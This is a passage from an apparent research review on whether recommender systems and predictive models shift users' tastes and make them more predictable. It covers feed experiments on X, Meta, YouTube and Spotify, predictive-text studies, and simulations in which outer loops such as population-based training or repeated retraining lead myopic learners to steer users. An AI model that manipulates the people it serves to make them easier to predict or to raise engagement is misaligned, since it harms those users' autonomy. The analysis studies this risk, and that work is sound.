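But it is only evidence about recommendations. It doesn't show whether they change people, as Russell claims, because a bot has no tastes that a video could change. The study also uses a person's recorded viewing to measure her own preferences, which she may have acquired on YouTube. Suppose years of recommendations had given someone a liking for far-right channels. By 2022 she would look for them without prompting, and a bot that followed the recommendations would watch milder things than she did. The method would then attribute her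 viewing entirely to her, because it can separate her present tastes from the present recommendations but can't show where those tastes came from.

That possibility is plausible for YouTube, because the company changed its algorithm substantially in 2019 and claimed to have cut the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore limit their findings to the period since then. They also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and they can't rule out that YouTube would have responded differently to the same videos at a normal pace.

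### Switching the algorithm off and on

Experiments on social media have lasted longer and used people's own accounts. In the largest, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not change detectably.

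*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, found that people felt warmer towards their own political group and colder towards the other immediately after reading tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm than after reading a chronological selection. Guess and colleagues asked about such feelings in general, between two weeks and three months after their experiment began. The two findings are compatible if the feelings fade after people stop reading. The Twitter study also notes that the Meta experiment could not capture changes in what people choose to post. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and users with chronological feeds will read them too.

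Gauthier and colleagues suspected another reason for the null result. Most people on Facebook had been using the algorithm for years, and if it had already changed them, switching it off might not change them back. Testing this requires switching an algorithm on for people who have not been using one. This was possible on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023 because users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological one.

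The researchers recruited active American users through a polling company, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. About half of each group switched feeds. The table gives the effect of each switch, in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

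| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

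Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every measure in the table except partisanship and affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. Switching it off had no significant effect on any measure. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves a person from the middle to about the 55th percentile. In the raw answers, 25.2 percent of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who did not switch. In the same two groups, 40.9 percent and 33.4 percent did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

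The direction of the change matches what the algorithm showed people. Conservative posts were somewhat more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (17.1 against 14.6 percent of posts), and posts from news outlets were much less common (11.3 against 26.7 percent). The shift in opinion seems to have occurred among Republicans and Independents and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

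The experiment didn't directly measure whether the effect lasted, because no group switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that it did from the difference between the two columns. Long-standing users of the algorithm didn't drift back when they lost it. Their combined attitudes changed by 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so the experiment would very likely have detected a reversal of 0.12.

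The researchers also found a plausible mechanism in the accounts people follow. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The gap was clearest for accounts of conservative political activists. The chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts, and the researchers estimate that if people who had switched to the algorithm had gone back, they would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than they otherwise would have. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

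The asymmetry may also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed respond more to a change of feed than people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues weighted the participants so that the two groups matched on characteristics such as age and education, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could account for some of it. An experiment that switched the algorithm on for a random group and later switched it off again would be a better test.

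Whichever explanation is right, the follow button is a problem for Freitas-Groff's argument, which relies on the assumption that changing someone takes a long series of recommendations. Following an account takes one click, and its posts then keep arriving until the user unfollows it. An algorithm can therefore have a lasting effect on what someone reads without first changing what she wants, and the reading may later change her tastes. The click also gives the platform information about her, so the same event can improve its predictions through learning as well as steering.

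Other experiments confirm that feeds and platforms can change attitudes under some conditions. Gauthier and colleagues cite Piccardi and colleagues (2025), who used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds, and found that this influenced affective polarisation. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarised. The null results from Meta and from the YouTube-like site suggest that ordinary differences between feeds have small effects over minutes to months, with X in 2023 as one of the exceptions. Given the experiments above, they can't support a general rule that feeds don't change attitudes.

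### Months of evidence about years of use

Russell's claim is about what happens to people who use a platform every day for years, but the feed experiments lasted three months at most. Longer experiments would be difficult to run because people drop out, paying them to keep an unfamiliar feed is expensive, and platforms can change their algorithms partway through without telling anyone. Gauthier and colleagues mention this last limitation even for their seven-week experiment. And since everyone on a platform reads posts from the same pool of writers, comparing its users can't show how the algorithm has affected those writers.

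We can't estimate the effect of five years by multiplying the effect of seven weeks, because a small change might build up, level off after the first month, or fade as people get used to the feed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite observational panel studies that tracked real users over many months and found that, on average, people's consumption of radical content on YouTube didn't increase over time. This makes a steady drift towards the extremes unlikely for the typical viewer. But a few viewers may still drift, and people may change in ways that have nothing to do with radical content, such as growing used to watching whatever comes next.

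Most of the outcomes measured were political opinions, which are a poor proxy for the tastes that a recommender's score depends on. Someone's view of the minimum wage affects a video platform's predictions only if it changes what she clicks on. Partisanship is also among the hardest things about a person to change, so the failure to move it in seven weeks is weak evidence of how easily a feed could turn an occasional viewer of chess videos into a regular one. The objection that influence is too small has decent support, but mainly for political opinions.

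### Does a shift in opinion make people more predictable?

None of these experiments measured predictability, and it can't be inferred from the average effects alone. In the X experiment, 19.6 percent of participants without the algorithm believed the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25.2 percent with it. If a forecaster knows only the share p who hold this belief, their expected squared error is at least p(1 − p), which rises from 0.158 without the algorithm to 0.188 with it. By this measure, X's algorithm made people harder to predict because it moved them closer to an even split.

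A forecaster who knows more could reach the opposite result from the same data. Suppose 28 percent of the participants are loyal Trump supporters, 70 percent of these hold the belief without the algorithm and 90 percent with it, and nobody else ever holds it. These numbers are invented, but they match the observed averages exactly, and Gauthier and colleagues find signs that the effect was concentrated among more loyal supporters. A forecaster who can tell who the loyal supporters are would see the average error fall from 0.059 to 0.025, because the supporters have become more uniform and everyone else was already fully predictable.

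So the same 5.6-point shift can raise one predictor's error and more than halve another's. A platform with years of data on its users is probably closer to the well-informed predictor.

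## Do people become more predictable when predictors guide them?

People behave more predictably while a predictor is making suggestions to them. The clearest evidence comes from typing, where people who see a list of likely next words write captions with a larger share of likely words. It is much less certain that they stay more predictable once the suggestions stop. In a large experiment on Spotify, the effects of a brief exposure to personalised recommendations quickly faded.

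### Why a falling error is not enough

A platform's prediction loss may fall because it has a better model, more data or changed users, and the loss alone can't show which.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, explain why the platform's own data don't settle the question. Clicks depend both on what people like and on what the recommender showed them. Engineers often test a new recommender on past clicks that they kept out of its training data. But if an older recommender influenced those clicks, the test favours whichever new recommender most resembles the old one. Outside researchers have even less information. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, note that the available data typically show what users chose, but not what the platform had recommended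 or how often it retrained its model.

An experiment like the one Freitas-Groff proposed could separate the explanations if it also measured predictability. Researchers would randomly give one group a recommender and withhold it from another. After some months, both groups would use the same neutral version of the service, such as one that shows everyone the same items in random order. One model, which nobody retrains during the experiment, would then forecast both groups' choices from the same kind and amount of information about each person. If it made smaller errors for the first group, the recommender must have changed people.

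A frozen model taken from the platform would have been trained on people who were using the recommender, and might forecast such people better for that reason alone. Training it on people in neither group would be safer, but it might then do badly on people who had settled into a new routine that was absent from its training data, even if that routine was very regular. Researchers could check for this by also fitting a fresh model to each group in the neutral setting, with equal amounts of data. They would also have to track people who left, because a recommender that drove away the least predictable users would otherwise seem to have made people more predictable.

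### A keyboard that suggests words

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, came close to the frozen-model part of this test. They asked 109 people to write captions for 12 photographs each on a touchscreen keyboard. For four photographs, the keyboard always showed three suggested words. For another four it showed none, and for the rest it showed suggestions only when the model was confident enough. The researchers used the same model to score every caption, including those written without suggestions. They counted a word as predictable if the model would have included it in its three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter.

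| Suggestions | Predictable words per caption | Other words per caption | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shown | 8.31 | 5.55 | 61% |
| Shown only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 57% |
| Never shown | 7.93 | 6.69 | 55% |

Always showing suggestions raised the share of predictable words by about 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 8. The share of words the model did not predict therefore fell by about an eighth. Most of the change came from people writing fewer unpredictable words, about 1.1 fewer per caption. The increase in predictable words was too small to distinguish clearly from zero. For example, a writer might put "man" instead of "hitter" or "baseball player". The captions also seemed to contain fewer adjectives, although the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data.

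The model was trained on captions that other people had already written, and the researchers didn't retrain it on what the participants typed. Its training therefore never rewarded it for influencing these writers. It suggested the words it rated most likely, so anyone who accepted a suggestion made its prediction correct.

A firm could still end up selecting for this effect. If it judged keyboards by how many of people's words the model anticipated, the version that always showed suggestions would beat the other two, even though all three used the same model. That comparison would be an outer loop that rewards steering. The firm might also choose that version because people like it. When the researchers asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, participants chose the one that always showed suggestions 206 times, the selective one 101 times and the one without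 suggestions 20 times. We couldn't tell from the firm's choice alone which reason it had.

The experiment lacked a neutral setting, because the researchers scored the first group of captions while people could still see the suggestions. They varied the order of the keyboards, so most participants wrote their unaided captions after using at least one keyboard with suggestions. Any habit they carried over would have narrowed the measured gap. But the session was meant to take about half an hour, too short to show how someone writes after years of predictive text.

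Arnold and colleagues also warn that participants may have guessed the study was about suggestions. The software encouraged 48 of them to repeat a practice round because they hadn't used any suggestions. The researchers don't claim that commercial keyboards have effects of the same size, or that the result extends to persuasive or longer writing.

### Writing with AI assistants

Newer assistants can supply whole sentences or drafts, and most experiments on them test whether they make people's texts more alike. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomised trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and one with 400 writing a pitch for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each trial wrote alone. The other half had to use an AI assistant at least once, but could otherwise use it as they liked.

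The assistant's full drafts were very similar to one another, and its stories often began with someone waking up. Most participants with access to it asked for at least one full draft (91 percent in the story trial and 83 percent in the pitch trial), but they rarely submitted one unchanged. Their edits and further requests made the final texts much more varied than the drafts, though still more alike than texts written without the assistant on most of the researchers' measures.

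Shorter suggestions can also have a large influence. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote short essays, some of them with an autocomplete tool that offered up to ten words at a time. Participants accepted only 12 percent of the suggestions they saw, but AI-suggested text made up 53 percent of the average Indian participant's essay and 42 percent of the average American's. Suggestions can make up much of a text even when writers accept few of them, because the tool keeps making new ones.

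The same experiment shows how a suggestion can make a poor forecast come true. When participants wrote about their favourite food, the tool often suggested pizza or sushi, and when they wrote about their favourite festival, it suggested Christmas. These may have been poor guesses about what an Indian participant was going to write, but if she accepted one, her essay became easier for that model to predict, whatever she would have written alone. This resembles the platform Shmueli and Tafti imagine, which pushes people towards its earlier forecasts, except that the tool had no separate system for pushing them.

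Similarity is an imperfect measure of predictability. Two stories can share a plot but have few sentences in common, so a model that could guess the plot might still do badly at predicting the next word. Texts on the same topic also resemble each other without AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) therefore compared every response with one fixed AI suggestion, including responses by people who had never seen it. Only similarity above the level found in those people's responses can count as AI influence.

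How similar the texts become also depends on the assistant. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people who used AI for story ideas wrote more similar stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a follow-up, argues that a more varied set of AI personas can counteract this.

Jo and Raghavan cite other studies suggesting that AI help may weaken people's creative performance after they lose access to it. That effect would be lasting, but it would not necessarily make people more predictable. Someone who has become worse at thinking of plots may write more conventional stories, or just less coherent ones.

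### Narrower tastes or more similar people?

Recommenders may narrow the range of things each person consumes, or make people more alike, and one can happen without the other. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues give an example with four people and four items. At first, each person consumes a different item. A recommender then gets all four people to consume both items A and B, so each person's range widens while the group becomes more alike.

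As with the shift in opinion on X, whether this makes people more predictable depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose everyone now divides their time equally between A and B. A forecaster who knows each person's habits goes from being right every time to being right half the time. One who knows only the group's totals goes from being right a quarter of the time to half the time. Greater similarity helps a predictor that knows little about the individual. A platform with a long history of each user benefits more when each user does a narrower range of things, so evidence that people have become more alike doesn't by itself show that the platform can predict them better.

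### Podcasts on Spotify

In the Spotify experiment, personalised recommendations narrowed each listener's range of podcasts but made listeners less alike. For two weeks in spring 2019, Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. All of them could see a shelf of ten podcasts on the app's home screen. For about half, a neural network chose the podcasts using their music history and demographic data. The others saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country. The experiment had no group without recommendations.

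The researchers measured each listener's range by the entropy of her listening across 13 categories. Entropy is zero if she listens to only one category and highest if she divides her listening equally among all of them. It also directly measures how predictable she is to a forecaster who knows only how she divides her listening. The lower the entropy, the less uncertain the forecaster is about which category she will choose next.

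Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 29 percent. Among people who listened to at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5 percent lower with the personalised shelf. Because that shelf also led more people to listen, the two groups of listeners weren't strictly comparable. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf, and found a fall of 11.3 percent. The researchers' measure of how much listeners differed from each other rose by 6 percent.

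When they included everyone, average entropy was 21 percent higher in the personalised group. People who played no podcasts counted as having zero entropy, and personalisation led some of them to start listening. A new listener does become harder to predict in one sense, since a forecaster could previously be sure that she would play none. So the sign of the effect depends on whether we want to predict if people listen or what they listen to.

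The fall in entropy may also be weak evidence about settled tastes. People who listened only because of the personalised shelf played about 1.5 podcasts on average. With so few podcasts, entropy depends heavily on how podcast makers label their shows. Someone who plays a single podcast has zero entropy if it has one category label, but more if it has several. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the fall came from podcasts with fewer labels.

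The researchers changed only the home screen, so the rest of the app is closer to a neutral setting. Among people who found podcasts elsewhere, such as by searching, entropy was 3.3 percent lower in the personalised group, compared with 17.7 percent lower for listening that began on the home screen. This suggests that personalisation had a small effect on what people looked for themselves, but the figures compare only those who listened, so they don't isolate the effect of personalisation.

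The researchers then tracked both groups for another two and a half months. The differences between the groups in how much people listened, how narrow their listening was and how much they differed from each other all shrank quickly, and some disappeared. The personalised shelf had also led more people to follow podcasts, but this didn't sustain the effect as following accounts seems to have done on X, perhaps because a listener still has to decide to play each podcast.

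This is good evidence that the effects of a brief nudge can wear off, but weak evidence about long-term use. The shelf disappeared once someone played or followed any podcast, so people who responded to it saw it for less than the full two weeks. The number of podcasts on Spotify's home screen also varied considerably in the months after the experiment, which may have affected how much people listened.

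### Years of algorithmic listening

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied ordinary music listening by more than 100 million users. They measured how varied each person's music was, treating songs as similar if people often put them on the same playlists. For the vast majority of users, music from recommendations, curated playlists and automated radio stations was less varied than the music they chose themselves. Over a year, people whose listening became more varied moved away from algorithmic listening.

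The researchers caution that this may not be cause and effect. A listener may use recommendations when she wants more of the same and search for music herself when she wants something different. A radio station generated from one song will sound fairly uniform whether or not it changes her taste.

A listener's score was fairly stable over time, with a correlation of 0.72 between one month and the next and 0.56 between months a year apart. The scores are ranks among people who listened about as much in the same month, so they would not change if everyone's listening narrowed together. The stability therefore shows that people with unusually broad tastes tend to stay broader than other users, but not whether users as a whole are becoming easier to predict.

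### When recommendations broaden what people consume

Other experiments have found effects in different directions. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) in which introducing a recommender left each person's range unchanged or widened it, but reduced diversity overall. In another, by Claussen and colleagues (2019), personalisation narrowed individuals' consumption, even in parts of a website that were not personalised. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues that found YouTube's recommendations made viewing more diverse in 2010.

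The findings may conflict partly because Lee and Hosanagar counted products, whereas the Spotify experiment counted categories. Someone who discovers ten new crime podcasts has widened her range by the first measure but may have narrowed it by the second. The algorithms and settings also differ, so there is little reason to expect the same result from every recommender.

Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* that recent studies of YouTube found only very mild ideological narrowing. They then asked large language models to reorder YouTube's suggestions to suit the viewing histories of 97 people. When told only to personalise, the models reduced the range of political views near the top of the list. But the study measured what people would be shown, and they might ignore the top suggestions.

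### Simulated users whose tastes can't change

Chaney and colleagues simulated a platform that repeatedly trains its recommender on behaviour that earlier recommendations influenced. They created 100 artificial users with fixed preferences and compared several common types of recommender with an ideal one that had exact data on how much each user would value each item. For each common type, they measured how much more the choices of similar users overlapped than they did under the ideal recommender.

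When the recommender trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it retrained after every round, the excess similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users valued what they consumed. The users who got the least value also tended to be the most similar to their nearest neighbour. Every type of recommender had this effect except the one that made random suggestions.

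The result depends on assumptions about how users behave. Each artificial user multiplies her estimate of an item's value by a factor that shrinks as the item moves down the list. The first item keeps its full value, the second keeps 57 percent and the tenth 16 percent, so she chooses the second item over the first only if she expects to value it at least 1.7 times as much. The researchers based these factors on observed click rates and report that other choices gave similar results. But every user must consume exactly one item per round, never the same one twice, so she can't stop using the platform or return to an old favourite.

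Above all, these users can't acquire new tastes. In a neutral setting, they would go back to choosing according to their original preferences. The simulation shows how a recommender could make behaviour more uniform without changing what anyone wants, but it can't show that real people would recover as easily. Results can differ in models that let interests change. Pedreschi and colleagues describe one by Jiang and colleagues in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly causes users' interests to degenerate, while adding randomness to their choices slows the process.

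### Is it just convenience?

Much of the evidence is consistent with people accepting suggestions because it saves them effort. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, autocomplete reduced the average time per essay by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans. Participants using the predictive keyboard reported less mental and physical effort, and suggestions helped slower typists most.

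People also relied less on AI text when they had a reason to stand out. Jo and Raghavan promised some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Among participants using AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied product pitches and copied less of the assistant's text. A smaller trial with stories showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. This is consistent with people accepting suggestions partly because it was easy. Still, even the AI users rewarded for originality wrote less varied text than people writing alone.

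Convenience probably explains only part of this. Arnold and colleagues point out that if people had only wanted to save effort, they would have written their shortest captions when they had to type every letter, but they wrote their longest. The researchers suspect that suggestions sometimes made people skip words. Someone about to describe a "green tennis court" might see "tennis" among the suggestions and leave out "green". Of the captions typed without suggestions, 69 percent contained at least one place where this could have happened. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

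Neither explanation requires pressure from prediction loss. The keyboard's model stayed fixed throughout the experiment, and Spotify computed its podcast recommendations beforehand and didn't update them. So neither system could learn from its effect on the participants, but people still changed what they wrote or listened to.

Even a perfect version of the frozen-model test would therefore not show why the system had this effect, which is the question reallyeli raised about Freitas-Groff's proposal. To answer it, researchers would also have to vary the training. They could compare two recommenders that serve people's present tastes equally well, only one of which was rewarded in training for how predictable people later became. If that one made people more predictable than the other did in the same neutral setting, this would be evidence that it had learned in training to steer people.

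## Do short training horizons keep a system from learning to steer?

A short training horizon does keep the simplest systems from learning to steer. But this protection is easy to lose, because it depends on how engineers select and retrain a system as well as on how they train it. Several large platforms also now train recommenders on results that arrive well after a recommendation, in some cases days later.

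The objection starts from how training works. Suppose a platform fits a model to last month's clicks. Adjusting the model changes its forecasts but not what people did last month, so the only way to lower the loss on those records is to learn to predict them better. A myopic learner that updates on live clicks is in a similar position. In both cases, the incentive to steer people exists but is what Krueger and colleagues call hidden.

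They describe training on stored data as a common but potentially brittle way to hide the incentive. Engineers who don't know which part of their method hides it may change that part for an unrelated reason. The experiments they published in 2020 show how this could happen.

### A bad forecast that pays off later

One test is a tiny prediction problem. At each step, the learner forecasts two random numbers with no information to go on. Both numbers average zero, so the best it can do by learning is to forecast zero for each. But if the second forecast is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step instead of varying as usual.

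Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. A learner that always forecasts zero then has an expected squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A learner that always forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first. Steering cuts the total loss by more than a third, even though it makes the second forecast worse.

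Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this. After each step, it moves each forecast a little towards the number that came up. Those numbers average zero, so the second forecast stays near zero. Raising it above 0.5 would reduce the error on the other number, but only one step later, and the update doesn't link that smaller error to the earlier forecast.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, each with its own copy of the problem. At regular intervals, the loop compares their latest losses, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as how fast they learn. If a learner's second forecast drifts above 0.5, its first number becomes easy to predict, its loss tends to fall, and the outer loop copies it. In large populations, the learners often ended up steering,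 even though each one was still myopic and the loss function hadn't changed.

Larger populations failed the test more often because they were more likely to contain such a lucky outlier. Shorter intervals also led to more failures because they gave the outer loop more chances to select.

Population-based training is an unusually powerful outer loop. It copies what the learners have learned, while most tuning methods can change only a learner's settings, and it selects many times during a single training run. An A/B test is a much slower outer loop run by people, so the failure rates in these experiments are weak evidence of how often a real platform would have the same problem.

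### An agent that plays against its past self

In a second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. A truly myopic agent should still defect, and a simple reinforcement learning method with no credit for later rewards learned to do so. When the researchers added population-based training, agents often cooperated. A different outer loop, which adjusted the agents to maximise their total reward over a given number of rounds, had the same effect, but only when it counted more than one round.

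Population-based training, however, led to cooperation even when it compared the agents after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training was picking up a correlation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is now receiving the benefit.

They found that a learner could make this mistake without any outer loop. Their form of Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action. Because the agent tends to repeat its last move, most of the rewards in each average come from times when it had just taken the same action, so cooperation can look about as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, although it gave no weight to future rewards.

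This result depended on the experiment's setup. The researchers gave the agent an invented memory of a bad outcome from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. The agent also couldn't see its own last move. A recommender with a full history of each user could tell whether a user clicked because the recommendation was good or because earlier recommendations had made that user easy to please. One with less information might attribute clicks to the type of video when months of exposure had caused them.

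### A simulated news site

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user visits, the recommender chooses an article for the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. The top article always makes users of that type more interested in its topic. It also makes them more or less likely to return, depending on how much the topic interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, and its training gives it no credit for either effect.

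Users of this site change no matter which recommender they get, so the experiment tested whether they would change more under population-based training, an outer loop that selected for accuracy. In 20 pairs of runs, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further with this training than without it. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps the site typically had only one type of user left.

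Accuracy rose faster too, so the extra drift might have come just from better recommenders. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop had changed users more than ordinarily trained ones when accuracy was above 60 percent, but less when it was below. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

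The result held only when the simulated site started with roughly equal numbers of each type of user and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests. The experiment shows that a firm can make a myopic system steer more without changing its training objective, but it can't show how much a real news site would change its readers this way.

### Moving learners around

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. At every step, each learner moves to a different copy of the environment. If a learner has made its old environment easier, the next learner to arrive benefits. The learner that did the steering therefore gains little or no advantage when the outer loop compares the learners' results.

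In the two simple tests, this reduced steering to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling into cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

In the simulated news site, context swapping made no significant difference to the drift under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the site become different over time, and what works for one audience may not work for another. A platform that rotated its models among groups of users could have the same problem if those groups had developed different tastes.

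### Retraining can amplify without planning

Most platforms retrain their models regularly, and in one sense retraining alone can lead a system to steer. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a simple model of what happens when each new predictor learns from data that the previous one influenced.

His example is a platform that forecasts how long people will watch a video. Part of the watch time depends on something the platform doesn't control, such as the video's quality, which he calls the stable signal. The rest depends on the forecast itself, because the platform displays videos with high forecasts more prominently. If f* is the stable signal and f(t) is the forecast in round t, then

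average watch time = αf* + βf(t)

Here α is the strength of the stable signal and β is the strength of the forecast's influence. The forecast with the lowest squared error on these data is the average itself, so retraining gives

f(t+1) = αf* + βf(t)

Retraining stops changing the forecast when f(t+1) and f(t) are equal. If we call that value f, then f = αf* + βf, so f = αf*/(1 − β). Subtracting this fixed point from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance from it by β. The forecast therefore converges if β is between −1 and 1.

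Suppose α = 0.2 and β = 0.9. The fixed point is then 0.2f*/0.1, or 2f*. For a video with f* = 10 minutes, a forecast that starts at 10 minutes rises to 11, then to 11.9, and eventually approaches 20. After ten rounds, 35 percent of the initial 10-minute gap remains (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so the forecast is about 16.5. If the platform had kept forecasting zero, people would have watched for only 2 minutes on average. Feedback eventually multiplies the effect of the stable signal by ten, from 2 minutes to 20, although nobody planned this and each round of training only fitted the latest data.

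When β is 1 or more, ordinary retraining has no such point to settle at, and the forecasts keep growing. Hardt shows that penalizing large forecasts can make retraining converge again, however strong the influence is. Engineers commonly use such penalties to keep a model from fitting the quirks of its training data, so some platforms may be limiting this feedback without intending to.

The strength of the influence can also vary from video to video, so retraining can favour the videos that respond most to promotion. Suppose one video has a stable signal of 10 minutes and β = 0.5, while another has 5 minutes and β = 0.9. With α = 0.2, the forecast settles at 4 minutes for the better video and 10 for the worse one. People spend more time on the worse video because the platform can push it more easily. This would be steering in its effect on people, even though the training method did not search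 for ways to steer them.

### When retraining makes forecasts worse

Hardt's model concerns average outcomes, so we can't use it to tell whether people's behaviour becomes less random. If watch times always vary by the same amount around their average, the stable forecast is also the most accurate one possible, and the platform can't gain anything more by steering. For clicks, the variation depends on the average, and retraining can lead away from the best forecast.

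In an invented example, a video has a stable signal of 0.25, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.9 as before. The chance of a click is then 0.05 plus 0.9 times the forecast. Retraining settles at a forecast of 50 percent, where the squared error is 0.25. The error would be only 0.05 at a forecast of 0, where 5 percent of people would click, or at a forecast of 100 percent, where 95 percent would. But if the platform started at 0, retraining would immediately raise the forecast. After ten rounds it would be 33 percent, with an error of about 0.23.

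Perdomo's extreme case works in a similar way. The event is always one percentage point more likely than a low forecast and one point less likely than a high one. If the first model forecasts 0 percent, the event happens 1 percent of the time, so the retrained model forecasts 1 percent. The event then happens 2 percent of the time, and the forecast keeps rising by one point per round. It reaches 50 percent after about 50 rounds and then alternates between 50 and 51.

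The error rises from 0.01 to about 0.25. Each new model fits the existing data slightly better than the one it replaces, but it does worse once the firm deploys it, until the forecast nears 50 percent. By the end, the forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

A firm can end up in this position by aiming for calibration, which is normally a sign of good forecasting. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor that passes a rich enough set of calibration tests is also performatively stable. Known algorithms can find such predictors efficiently, even if people's responses jump suddenly, as when school counsellors give extra help only to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed cutoff. Nothing in this process leads to the performatively optimal predictor, so the firm may miss the whole gain from steering.

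This is good support for the objection, but a stable predictor can still change what people do. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that sampling errors in one model affect the data for the next, and so pass into later models. In Hardt's update with β = 0.9, nine tenths of each round's error would carry over to the next. If every round added an independent error of the same typical size, the accumulated error would settle at about 2.3 times that size. Some of what people watch would then depend on chance errors in old data.

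Retraining also produces information that a firm could use to steer deliberately. Hardt shows that three successive models can be enough to work out how strongly people respond to the firm's forecasts. With forecasts of 10, 11 and 11.9 minutes, the second change is 0.9 times the first, so β is 0.9. The stable part of the watch time is 11 − 0.9 × 10, or 2 minutes. A firm could therefore learn the strength of its influence without running an experiment, provided that videos' appeal and people's responses stay the same between rounds. The calculation gives only average responses.

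### Simulated users and a longer horizon

The strongest reply to the objection is that some systems aren't myopic. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared short and long horizons in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Russell co-wrote the paper, so it also shows how he and his colleagues think the mechanism could work.

In their simulation, users' tastes and items both correspond to directions on a circle. The closer an item is to a user's taste, the more engagement it produces. At each step, the recommender chooses a mix of items and the user picks one. Her tastes then tend to move towards those she expects the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, and much less random in one than in the other. A recommender can get more engagement from users in those regions because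 their choices are easier to predict.

Two recommenders used the same training algorithm. The first one's reward counted only immediate engagement, while the second's also counted later engagement, with each step given 99 percent of the weight of the step before. A third recommender had the same long horizon as the second, but its reward also counted how well its recommendations suited users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives the average total for each.

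| Engagement judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon, modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
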